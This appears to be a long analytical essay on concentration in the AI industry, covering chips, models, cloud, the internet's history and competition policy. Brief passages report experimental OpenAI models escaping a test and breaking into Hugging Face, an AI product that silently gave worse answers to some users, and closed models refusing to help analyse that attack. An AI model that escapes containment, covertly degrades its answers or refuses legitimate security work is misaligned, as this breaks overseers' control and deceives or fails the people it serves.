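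Finding a particular flaw is partly a threshold use, because once a model can recognize the mistake, a better model adds little, and many defenders can search at once. Attackers and defenders are still in a race, since a flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it. But after a user installs the fix, a better model doesn't help an attacker exploit that flaw. A lead of a few months can therefore produce lasting protection, even for people who never had access to Mythos Preview.

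Anthropic still decided whose software was checked first. A small software company outside the programme had to search its own code with weaker models, while participants had a head start. One participant, Palo Alto Networks, which sells security services, said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in less than three weeks. Those models included OpenAI's, which its smaller competitors could also use.

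Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting access is a brittle defence because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they would rather strengthen defences across society. The restriction on Mythos Preview makes most sense as a way to allow time for that work. Open-weight models are only about half a year behind in cyber capabilities, so software that nobody has fixed by the time they catch up is exposed.

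### Ten thousand agents

Even people with the same model may not be equally able to use it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a smooth flow, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that about 10,000 agents worked at once, wrote about 130 billion tokens, and found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. A single agent working at the same pace would have needed about a century.

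OpenAI used an internal model significantly more capable than any it sold, so outsiders were behind in access as well as scale. Equal access would not have closed the gap in scale. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million, and a mathematician with a $50,000 grant could buy less than 1 percent of it.

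OpenAI's scale also let it start late. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for most of a year, with help from several companies' models. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They were preparing a more readable version when rumours of their progress reached OpenAI. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September and had its Navier–Stokes proof by 5 September. Both teams relied heavily on published work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

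Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work he and Alpöge did using its models. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of this work before its release. The company cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Anyone who rents a model from a potential competitor takes a similar risk.

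The better model probably mattered as much as the number of agents. Nearly 100 of the same agents, working for about 50 hours, had already solved a version of the Euler problem. TasteVal gives a rough idea of how much extra spending can help when the model stays the same. Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised the total cost by 53 percent and the model's efficiency by 38 percent. That gain is equivalent to 1.4 months of progress, although the result is consistent with no gain. If the gain is real, a follower with money can close part of the gap by spending more.

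Running more agents helps most when it is easy to recognize success. Suppose each agent has one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem, and the agents work independently. The chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n,

which is 1 percent for 100 agents and 63 percent for 10,000. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so one success is enough. A law firm that generated 10,000 arguments would still have to guess which one would persuade the judge.

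The cost of such an effort should fall quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen about tenfold a year. If that continued for two years, $6.5 million worth of work would cost $65,000, which many university departments could afford. Those departments would be too late to find this proof first, but they can build on it for free because OpenAI has published it. In contrast, a trading firm that used 10,000 agents to find a mispriced share would keep the profit, and the opportunity would be gone by the time others could afford the same search two years later.

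## Which parts of the AI industry became more concentrated from 2020 to 2026?

Chip manufacturing became far more concentrated between 2020 and 2026, as AI chips came increasingly from one manufacturer. Ownership of AI computing also became more concentrated, and Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share had reached 71 percent by the end of 2025. One company dominated chip design throughout the period. The market for models went from a near-monopoly to several strong competitors, and models became much cheaper to use.

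The table gives figures for each layer from around 2020, around 2023 and the latest date available. Definitions differ between layers, so the figures are better for tracking one layer over time than for comparing layers.

| Layer | Measure | Near 2020 | Near 2023 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue | 53.1% (Q3 2021) | 62.3% (Q2 2024) | 72.5% (Q2 2026) |
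| Chip design | Nvidia's share of AI chip sales | 80.6% (2020) | Over 90% (early 2024) | About 90% (August 2026) |
| Models | Concentration index (HHI) | OpenAI nearly alone | 4,558 (early 2023) | 2,086 (early 2026) |
| Consumer assistants | ChatGPT's share of website visits | No such product | 82.5% (March 2024) | About 65% (January 2026) |
| Hosting of open models | None available | Hardly existed | No reliable shares | No reliable shares |
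| Applications | Start-ups' share of business spending | No figure | 36% (2024) | 63% (2025) |
| Business users | EU firms that use AI | 8% (2021) | 8% (2023) | 20% (2025) |

### Chip manufacture

TSMC makes chips that other companies design, a business known as foundry work. The market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 53.1 percent in the third quarter of 2021 (Jeong, *The 3Q Foundry Market Grew by 12%... TSMC-Samsung Gap Slightly Widened*). The share rose to 62.3 percent in the second quarter of 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024) and 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (TrendForce, *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26*, 2026).

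Samsung came second in 2026 with 5.9 percent, followed by SMIC with 5.4, UMC with 3.9 and GlobalFoundries with 3.2. The concentration index for these five is

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² ≈ 5,346.

The remaining firms are so small that they add only about 10 points. A score near 5,350 is equivalent to a market with fewer than two equal-sized firms. The index must have been lower in 2021, when TSMC held 53.1% of the market. If a single rival had held the rest, the score would have been 53.1² + 46.9², or about 5,019, and with more rivals it would have been lower.

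Counterpoint Research similarly estimates TSMC's share at 73 percent for early 2026. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng 2026) forecasts only 44 percent for the year because it uses the research firm IDC's broader definition of the market, which includes chip packaging and companies that manufacture their own designs. The narrower definition is more useful here, since a company with a new AI chip can't hire a packaging firm to make it. Neither definition isolates AI chips, where TSMC's share is higher still.

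### Nvidia's rivals use the same factories

In 2020 Nvidia earned $3.2 billion from AI processors for data centres. The research firm Omdia put that at 80.6 percent of the market (TechRadar, *Nvidia has absolutely trounced AMD in this vital chip area*). Omdia left out Intel's general-purpose Xeon processors, which also did a lot of AI work, so Nvidia's share of all chips used for AI was lower (Fierce Sensors, *Nvidia has 80% share of AI processors, Omdia says, except…*).

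The later figures cover somewhat different categories. TweakTown's *NVIDIA is the 'kingmaker' with projected $87 billion in AI* put Nvidia's share of AI graphics chips at more than 90 percent in early 2024, and Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) put its share of AI accelerators at about 90 percent in August 2026. Part of the rise since 2020 may come from these differences in definition.

*Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) reported that Nvidia supplied only about three-fifths of AI computing power. This is consistent with the 90 percent figure because Google has mostly kept the chips it designs for its own data centres. Those chips add to the world's computing power but hardly appear in chip sales. Estimates of computing power are rough and don't go back to 2020. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and other designers from 2024,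 and the high end of most of its ranges is about twice the low end.

Nvidia's competitors are growing. Huxiu reports that AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion, and that about 150 companies were designing AI chips. *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's chips and Oracle agreed to rent them out. It adds that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments involve Google's chips. Some of Nvidia's largest customers are also trying to replace it. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) calculates that hyperscalers, which are building rival chips, supplied $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue last quarter.

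If these efforts succeed, chip design will become less concentrated, but chip manufacturing won't. TSMC makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so a customer who switches between them still depends on the same factories. TrendForce reported that AI chip orders had filled TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre production lines. In October, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) described the company as increasingly explicit about the bargaining power this gives it.

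### Where the 88 percent comes from

Three developers account for about 88 percent of American companies' use of language models through APIs, according to a widely repeated figure. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) uses this figure to argue that businesses need open models. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which develops open models.

Kostanyan credits the figure to the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which published it in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which came first in the results, so it benefits if Anthropic looks strong. Kostanyan's employer benefits if the market looks concentrated. These interests are a reason to check how Menlo got the number, though they don't make it wrong.

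Menlo surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies in November 2025. They estimated how much of their AI work each model did. Menlo then gave more weight to larger users and compared the results with published accounts. Its estimated shares were

- Anthropic: 12 percent in 2023, 40 percent in 2025
- OpenAI: 50 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2025
- Google: 7 percent in 2023, 21 percent in 2025

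The combined share of these three rose from 69 to 88 percent, which suggests a clear increase in concentration, but the concentration index may have either risen slightly or fallen a lot. In 2023 the three contributed 2,693 points, and the remaining 31 percent of the market could have added up to 961. In 2025 they contributed 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770 points, and the remaining 12 percent could have added at most 144. The index could have fallen because no company in 2025 was as large as OpenAI had been in 2023.

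Other samples give very different shares. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), based on a smaller survey, put the same three companies at 77 percent only months earlier. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, found that OpenAI's share of its customers' use fell from 82.7 percent in October 2024 to 55.3 percent in September 2025, while Anthropic had 7.3 percent. Langfuse probably sees little of programmers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code, and 7.3 percent is hard to believe as a share of spending given Anthropic's large revenue. But both samples show OpenAI losing its early dominance.

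Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found the same for the wider market. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent in three years, and the concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, the equivalent of going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. Du had no sales data and estimated the shares indirectly. Du calls the latest score moderate because it is below 2,500, but American authorities now regard anything above 1,800 as high.

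The market for consumer assistants has changed in a similar way. The web-analytics company Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 87 percent in January 2025 to about 65 percent a year later, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 6 percent to more than 20 percent. These figures exclude phone apps and the AI answers in Google's search results, so they probably understate Google's reach.

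### Cheap models and expensive chips

Concentration rose in some layers and fell in others partly because competition in one layer can increase profits in the layer beside it. Suppose a customer will pay up to $10 for a task that needs a model and an hour on a chip, and providing that hour costs the chip's owner $1. If only one developer has a suitable model and many companies rent out chips, an hour rents for about $1 and the developer can keep nearly $9. If many developers have equally good models but chips are scarce, the developers bid the rent up to nearly $10, and the chip's owner keeps nearly $9.

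The business scholar Clayton Christensen described this pattern in 2003. When one part of a product becomes interchangeable, profits tend to move to a neighbouring part that isn't. Companies that assembled personal computers, for example, competed away most of their profits, while Intel and Microsoft became very rich by supplying the parts that were hard to replace.

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only publicly available model that could score 42 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, according to the investment firm a16z, a small open model could reach the same score for 6 cents per million. Across six tests, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so they may not last.

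Du found that the price of low-cost models halved about every 13 months, but that flagship prices showed no clear trend. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, found that OpenAI's flagship prices fell and then rose again. A developer can charge a lot for a model that has no equivalent, but competitors can undercut it once they catch up. For example, in January 2025 DeepSeek priced its R1 reasoning model at 55 cents per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1.

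Chipmakers have had much less competition of this kind. Huxiu reports that Nvidia's margin on its best AI chips, which sell for about $30,000 each, had reached 75 percent, some 20 points above its nearest competitor's. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC's operating margin was 58.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. On revenue of $46.7 billion, that is an operating profit of about $27 billion, in a quarter when Anthropic made an operating loss.

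Anthropic's loss partly reflects how fast it is growing, so the contrast understates how much money there is in models. Nvidia's margin would fall if Google and AMD could supply enough good chips to end the scarcity, but they would need TSMC to make them, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

### Hosts and applications

The companies that host open models have no such protection, because their competitors can offer the same models. Tully and colleagues name Fireworks, Baseten, Modal and Together as start-ups that compete with the hyperscalers' own hosting services, mainly on speed and convenience. Nobody publishes reliable market shares for open-model hosting.

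Applications look much more open to newcomers. Tully and colleagues estimate that start-ups received 63 percent of businesses' spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot was the first successful coding assistant and had the advantages of a large company, but the start-up Cursor took many of its customers by adding features faster. Cursor also let programmers use whichever developer's model was best.

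But a start-up isn't necessarily small or independent. General-purpose assistants made up $7.2 billion of the $19 billion that businesses spent on applications, and ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot led that category. If Menlo counts OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups, part of the start-ups' gain went to the companies that already lead in AI models.

### Who uses AI

Generative AI use has spread widely but unevenly. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in richer countries used it in the second half of 2025, up from 22.9 percent in the first half of the year. In poorer countries, the share rose from 13.1 to 14.1 percent. The gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but people in richer countries were still about 1.75 times as likely to use generative AI as people in poorer ones. The United States, home of most of the leading developers,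 ranked 24th, with 28.3 percent, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 64 percent.

A country's income matters a lot to how much it uses AI, though it isn't decisive. In September 2025 Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent more income per person typically used Claude about 0.7 percent more per person. If that held at all income levels, a country ten times as rich per person would use Claude about five times as much per person. Yan Liu and He Wang of the World Bank found that middle-income countries accounted for more than half of visits to AI websites in March 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1 percent.

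Businesses were slower to adopt AI at first. According to Eurostat, about 8 percent of EU firms with at least 10 employees used AI in both 2021 and 2023, but 20 percent did in 2025. That year the share ranged from 42 percent in Denmark to 5 percent in Romania, and large firms in every country were still more likely to use AI than small ones. When a firm starts using ChatGPT, AI use becomes more widespread, but OpenAI also gains a customer.

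### Do the alternatives have users?

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a map of the industry by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else. The Decentralization Research Center published it in October 2026. Vance-Law and Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives and described nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They argue that these alternatives don't need to match the frontier to be useful.

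The market figures support the first part of this finding. The second part is harder to interpret, because a system can work well and still have hardly any users. People who build alternatives are also likely to be optimistic about them.

Among the alternatives, open-weight models have the best evidence of use, but that evidence is mixed. In Menlo's survey, Tully and colleagues estimate that open-weight models' share of American companies' AI use fell from 19 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025, partly because Meta's Llama, the most popular of them, had stagnated. Chinese models accounted for only 1 percent of use. Cloutier and colleagues even say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but they consider the Chinese models of mid-2026 capable of many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Menlo's survey predates these newer models.

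Menlo's shares also approximate shares of spending, which understate the use of cheap models. If open models cost a fifth as much per token as closed ones, their 11 percent of spending would buy about 38 percent of the tokens. A company that runs a model on its own computers may not appear in the figures.

An alternative to closed models can also be valuable to people who rarely use it. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. Kostanyan reports that leading closed models refused to help analyze the attack because their safeguards classified the work as hacking. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

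### Influence without market share

Market share is a poor measure of influence over governments, which is much of what people fear about centralized power. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks of AI, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing those risks. If developers can persuade governments to regulate them lightly, the public loses some of its protection even in a market with many competitors.

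Some of this influence comes from organizations that don't appear in the table. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which makes neither chips nor models.

Market share can also overstate a company's power. In 2020, TSMC already made more than half of the world's contract-manufactured chips, but new American export rules forced it to stop supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers. The United States had this power over TSMC because the company's factories depended on American equipment.

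## Did the internet centralize, and will AI follow it?

In the 1990s, many people expected the internet to take power away from governments and large companies. A few companies now run most of the services people use on it, and pessimists about AI often cite this as a warning. But only some layers of the internet centralized, and network effects, one of the main causes, have so far been weaker in AI.

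### A network without a centre

The internet's design goes back to a Cold War problem. If every message passes through a central switch, an enemy can disable the whole network by destroying that switch. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, proposed connecting each station to several neighbours. Messages would travel in blocks of a standard format, and each station would store a block briefly, then forward it by whatever route still worked. Engineers now call this packet switching. As ibiblio's *Internet Pioneers* explains, this distributed network went further than a decentralized one, which has several hubs and cuts people off when their hub fails.

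Baran wanted a network that could survive damage, but one company can still control such a network. A cloud company, for example, can spread its machines over five continents so that no single failure stops the service, and still decide who may use it.

The internet's protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, also limited control. Anyone who followed them could connect a computer or start a service without asking permission. *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) concluded that governments had no sovereignty online and no means of enforcement worth fearing. Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was angry about a new American law that threatened people with a $250,000 fine for indecent language on the internet. He paid little attention to the companies that might one day run the internet. The only businesses he attacked were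 the old media industries, which he considered increasingly obsolete.

Yochai Benkler, a law professor, made a more careful case in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). Its opening chapter, *A Moment of Opportunity and Challenge*, argues that since the mid-19th century, reaching a large audience had required expensive machinery such as printing presses and broadcast transmitters, so those who could pay for it decided what everyone else read and heard. By 2006 about a billion people had a computer and an internet connection. Some 50,000 volunteers had written Wikipedia, and 4.5 million had lent spare computing power to SETI@home, which searched for signals from other civilizations. Benkler thought this kind of cooperation could become central to the economy if the law permitted it, and warned that established industries were trying to change the law.

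### From thousands of providers to a few platforms

The internet once had many small providers. Benkler (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power*, recalls that more than 5,000 companies sold internet access, because they needed little more than a bank of modems and a phone line. Faster connections required fibre, which is expensive to lay, and most homes ended up with few providers to choose from.

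The services people use over those connections are concentrated too:

- search: Google handles about 90 percent of American searches
- social media: about 3.5 billion people a day used at least one of Meta's apps in late 2025
- app stores: Apple's and Google's systems run nearly all the world's smartphones
- cloud computing: Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 67 percent of business spending in the second quarter of 2026

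The cloud figure comes from CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three companies' combined share at 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023 and 63 percent two years later. Their separate shares in 2025 were 29, 20 and 13 percent, which contribute 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410 points to the concentration index. That is moderate, and far below the score of about 5,350 for chip manufacturing. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that the share of Amazon, the leader, fell by three percentage points over the following year, while Google's rose by three.

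### Why people ended up on the same platforms

A social network is more useful when more of your friends are on it. Suppose 60 of your friends use one service, 40 use another, and the two don't connect. You will probably join the larger one even if the smaller is a little better, which gives the next person a stronger reason to do the same. If the services exchanged messages, you could reach all 100 friends from either and would pick the better one. Early telephone companies had the same problem. The sociologist Paul Starr writes in The American Prospect (2011) that some American offices needed two telephones, one from Bell and one from its local rival, to reach all their customers.

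Security also favours large providers. Because anyone can start a service on the internet, spammers and criminals can get in too, and a small site may lack the expertise to defend against them. Many sites therefore hire a company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites and filters out attacks. When Cloudflare's systems failed on 18 November 2025, X and ChatGPT went down too.

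Convenience can keep people on a dominant platform even when the alternatives are free. Android lets people install apps from outside Google's store, but Benkler found that most people apparently didn't bother. Tim Wu, a law professor who advised the Biden White House on competition, thinks the big platforms have relied on this for the past decade. In Policy Prompt's *Convenience Costs*, he describes shoppers who stay with Amazon because they don't want to enter their details on another site.

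Advertising lets a platform charge its users nothing, which puts a competitor that needs a subscription fee at a disadvantage. It can also let a platform charge businesses more once they depend on it. In a review of Wu's book *The Age of Extraction*, Washington Monthly (2025) reports that Amazon's fees rose from about 19 percent of a seller's revenue in 2014 to more than 50 percent in 2023. Sellers also bid against one another for the sponsored places at the top of the search results, spending more than $56 billion in 2024. If a product sells for $20 and costs $9 to make, the rise from 19 to 50 percent would cut the seller's profit from $7.20 to $1. Part of the increase pays for storage and delivery, which more sellers now buy from Amazon, so it isn't all due to market power.

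The platforms also bought potential rivals. Google acquired YouTube in 2006, and Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for about $19 billion in 2014. The American government later sued to undo the Facebook deals, but in November 2025 a judge ruled that the company, by then called Meta, had no monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube competed with it. TikTok had grown to more than a billion users in a few years, which shows that network effects don't protect a leader from every competitor.

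### Email, an open system with a few large providers

Closed platforms are not the only cause of centralization on the internet. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), Nottingham argues that open standards are necessary but not sufficient to prevent it. He defines centralization as one party, or a small group, being able to exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from something the internet does. Standards can let many companies offer a service, but they can't make people choose the small ones.

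Email is his clearest example. Its protocol lets anyone run a mail server and exchange messages with every other server. But defences against spam grew more complicated, which made servers harder to run. If the upkeep takes ten hours a month at $50 an hour, an office with 20 mailboxes pays $25 a month for each, several times what a large provider would charge. Large providers also decide for themselves what counts as spam. Gmail had 1.5 billion users by 2018, so if it rejects mail from a small server, that server is nearly useless to its owner. The owner has little recourse, and Google would hardly notice if the small server rejected Gmail's mail in return.

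Operators can also abandon a standard. The chat protocol XMPP lets users of different services talk to one another, but many of the largest services that adopted it didn't allow this. Google Talk allowed it for several years, until Google replaced Talk with a product that didn't. Nottingham points out in *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?* that even when a standard removes one point of control, another often takes its place.

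Because email still runs on an open protocol, a Gmail customer can write to people who use any other provider, and a company that owns its domain name can change providers without telling its customers. Facebook's users lack these options. Email is concentrated, but its largest providers have less control over their users than a closed network of the same size would.

### Does every communication industry close?

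Wu had predicted the internet's consolidation in *The Master Switch* (2010), which describes a recurring "Cycle" in the American telephone, radio, film and television industries. *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, by Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, summarizes the stages. A new technology begins open and full of utopian hopes. Customers tire of its poor quality and older companies feel threatened, so a mogul takes control, often with the government's help. The closed industry has a golden age, and eventually another invention starts the Cycle again.

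The telephone comes closest to this pattern. After Bell's first patents expired in 1894, farmers' cooperatives and local businesses set up their own networks, and by 1907 they had 3.1 million telephones to Bell's 3.0 million. Bell then bought many of these networks and became a monopoly. Decherney and colleagues find that even the telephone doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since many of the independents hoped to become monopolists themselves.

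In The American Prospect, Starr mainly objects that Wu never identifies a cause that would make the Cycle repeat. Wu's cases all come from one country in one century, and "open" and "closed" change meaning between them. Starr also denies that a closed industry must restrict what people can say. The early American post office was a monopoly, but Congress had it carry newspapers cheaply regardless of their opinions. Bell had to carry everyone's calls on equal terms.

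Decherney and colleagues add that other theories predict the opposite sequence. The economist George Stigler argued in 1951 that companies in a young industry have to make their own inputs because nobody sells them yet, and that specialist suppliers appear as the market grows. Cable television fits Stigler's theory better than it fits the Cycle. Half of American cable channels had ties to cable operators in 1990, but only 6 percent did in 2009. AI has examples of both patterns. Specialist firms now rent out AI chips, while OpenAI and the cloud companies are designing their own.

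These objections make the Cycle a poor basis for forecasting AI. Wu was right that the internet would consolidate, but unless we know what causes the pattern, we can't predict whether the next technology will follow it.

### What stayed decentralized

The lower layers of the internet are still open. No company owns the web's protocols, and anyone can publish a site without a publisher's approval, though most readers may find it through Google. Wikipedia is still free and written by volunteers. Some parts have become harder to control. Network operators could once read and alter the web pages that passed through their equipment, but encryption now prevents this on most sites.

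Linux never won many desktop users, and Catalini points out that its success had to wait for the cloud. Its early supporters didn't expect it to succeed there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the cloud's servers, so they can charge rent for the computers Linux runs on, even though they can't take Linux away from anyone. Open-weight models may end up in the same position, since the largest ones need a data centre.

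### How AI differs

Benkler's hopes depended on a billion people already owning the equipment. Frontier AI has always needed equipment that few can afford, so by the same reasoning only a few should be able to produce it. AI never had an equivalent of the 5,000 access providers. Yet the market for models has so far become less concentrated, unlike the internet, which became more concentrated.

The internet's winners also had a head start in AI. Amazon, Google and Meta paid for many of their data centres with money from shopping, search and social media, and Wu expects AI to reinforce their advantage. But newcomers can still enter the market. Haranas reports that Anthropic and SpaceX joined the top ten cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026.

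Korinek and Vipra noted that chatbots lack the network effects of social networks. Agents could change this. If shops have to approve each agent separately, they will start with the agents that bring the most customers, and more people will then choose those agents because they work at more shops.

An open standard might help. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other companies' software and data, and competitors including OpenAI adopted it. But shops will want to keep out fraudulent agents, and the easiest way is to admit only a few well-known ones. A small developer's agent, like a small mail server, could then use the right protocol and still not be trusted.

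Convenience matters at least as much for AI. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would power a new version of Siri, the iPhone's built-in assistant. People who would never compare chatbots will use whatever Siri offers. OpenAI also began testing advertising in ChatGPT early in 2026. Advertising may be less of an advantage than it was for search, because a chatbot's answer takes more computing, which ad revenue has to cover.

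The largest difference in AI's favour is that people can copy a model's weights. Benkler describes Gnutella, a file-sharing program that two AOL employees released in March 2000. AOL tried to withdraw it a day later, but the program was free software, and other people kept copying and improving it. In 2009, by contrast, Amazon deleted *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because the company that had uploaded them lacked the rights. A developer can similarly withdraw a closed model, but can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. However, volunteers could improve Gnutella on a home computer, while building a much better successor to an open-weight model usually takes a great many chips.

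### Who are today's telephone companies?

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, uses the internet's history to argue for open AI. He compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to the telephone and computer companies that could have made the early internet a closed system, rather than to the later platforms. He argues that those companies failed to close it because of choices made by particular people. Vint Cerf helped design protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed a web that anyone could build on.

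Konwinski fears that AI is becoming a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need a private company's approval to do important work. He cites an Anthropic policy that allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed it had the right to decide. He wants public, philanthropic and corporate money to fund a "research commons" that would give scientists from many institutions the computing power and models to work at the frontier.

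Konwinski is right that the internet's openness wasn't inevitable. The history also supports his call for public funding, since the Defense Department paid for the internet's early development, as Starr points out in arguing against Wu. But Konwinski leaves out that Google, Amazon and Facebook then built their platforms on the open protocols he praises. An open foundation for AI could also end up supporting a few very large companies.

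The analogy is weakest on cost. A protocol is cheap to adopt and becomes more valuable as more people use it. Cerf's protocols date from the 1970s and still carry the internet's traffic, and nobody had to outspend the telephone companies to keep them in use. A frontier model loses much of its value when a better one appears, so the commons would have to keep paying for new ones. Konwinski accepts that the commons could not match the largest developers' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push its researchers toward methods the others had overlooked.

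## Which policies push AI toward centralization or diffusion?

Konwinski's research commons would need public money, but governments can also influence who controls AI without funding research. They can stop companies from buying their competitors, help customers switch providers, restrict exports and regulate dangerous models. Most of these policies can either centralize or diffuse AI, depending on their details.

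### Mergers and partnerships

Merger control keeps competitors independent. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, which licenses processor designs to many of Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

AI companies often license a start-up's technology and hire most of its staff instead of buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that this deal still counted as a merger, but allowed it because Inflection was a weak competitor. In December 2025 Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip start-up Groq, reportedly for $20 billion. An authority that examines only purchases of whole companies will miss these deals.

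Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers are harder to judge. Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that the deals could require developers to spend much of the money invested in them on the investor's cloud. But Anthropic became a leading developer with money from Amazon and Google, so a ban on such investments might have left fewer strong competitors. Regulators would do better to forbid particular terms, such as exclusivity.

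### Making it easier to leave

Data portability lets customers take their data to a competitor, and interoperability lets competing products work together. In the earlier example, a rival assistant had to be worth about $60 more to a new user because it needed six months to learn their habits. If a file exported from the old assistant cut that to one month, about $10 would be enough.

European law gives people the right to move personal data they have given a company, but that right doesn't clearly cover what an AI assistant has inferred about them. For businesses, the EU's Data Act bans cloud providers from charging customers to switch providers, starting in January 2027.

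Regulators can also make a company open its platform, much as Judge Mehta ordered Google to share search data. Meta planned to bar rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp starting in January 2026, which would have left only its own. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule. Such orders favour diffusion, but regulators must then decide which of a platform's security objections are genuine.

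### Public computers and public ownership

Public computing centres give researchers and small firms access to chips they couldn't otherwise afford. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* ask governments to provide this access, along with shared datasets and testing tools. The European Union's version is the AI "gigafactory", a centre with about 100,000 advanced chips and both public and private funding.

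If each of those chips did the work of 2.5 H100s, one gigafactory would have about 15 percent of the computing power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That is plenty for many universities and start-ups, but not enough to keep up with a company that quadrupled its computing power in a year. Much of the money would go to Nvidia and TSMC, so a policy that spreads access to chips can also strengthen the companies that make them.

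A government can go further and own the model. In September 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. They had trained it on 15 trillion tokens using a national supercomputer. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 13 times as much computing as Covenant-72B, the volunteers' largest model. Apertus was well behind the best models of its day, but no company can withdraw it. Its successors depend on politicians continuing to fund them.

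Public ownership of shares in AI companies could give citizens some of AI's profits without giving them any say in how companies use AI. For example, when the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. If the government voted independently, it would gain a kind of control over AI that private shareholders have now, and citizens would depend on elections and courts to limit that control.

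### Export controls and bans on Chinese models

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, revising the details several times. In July 2026 Amodei, writing for Anthropic, called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. He is most afraid that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them for permanent military superiority or repression.

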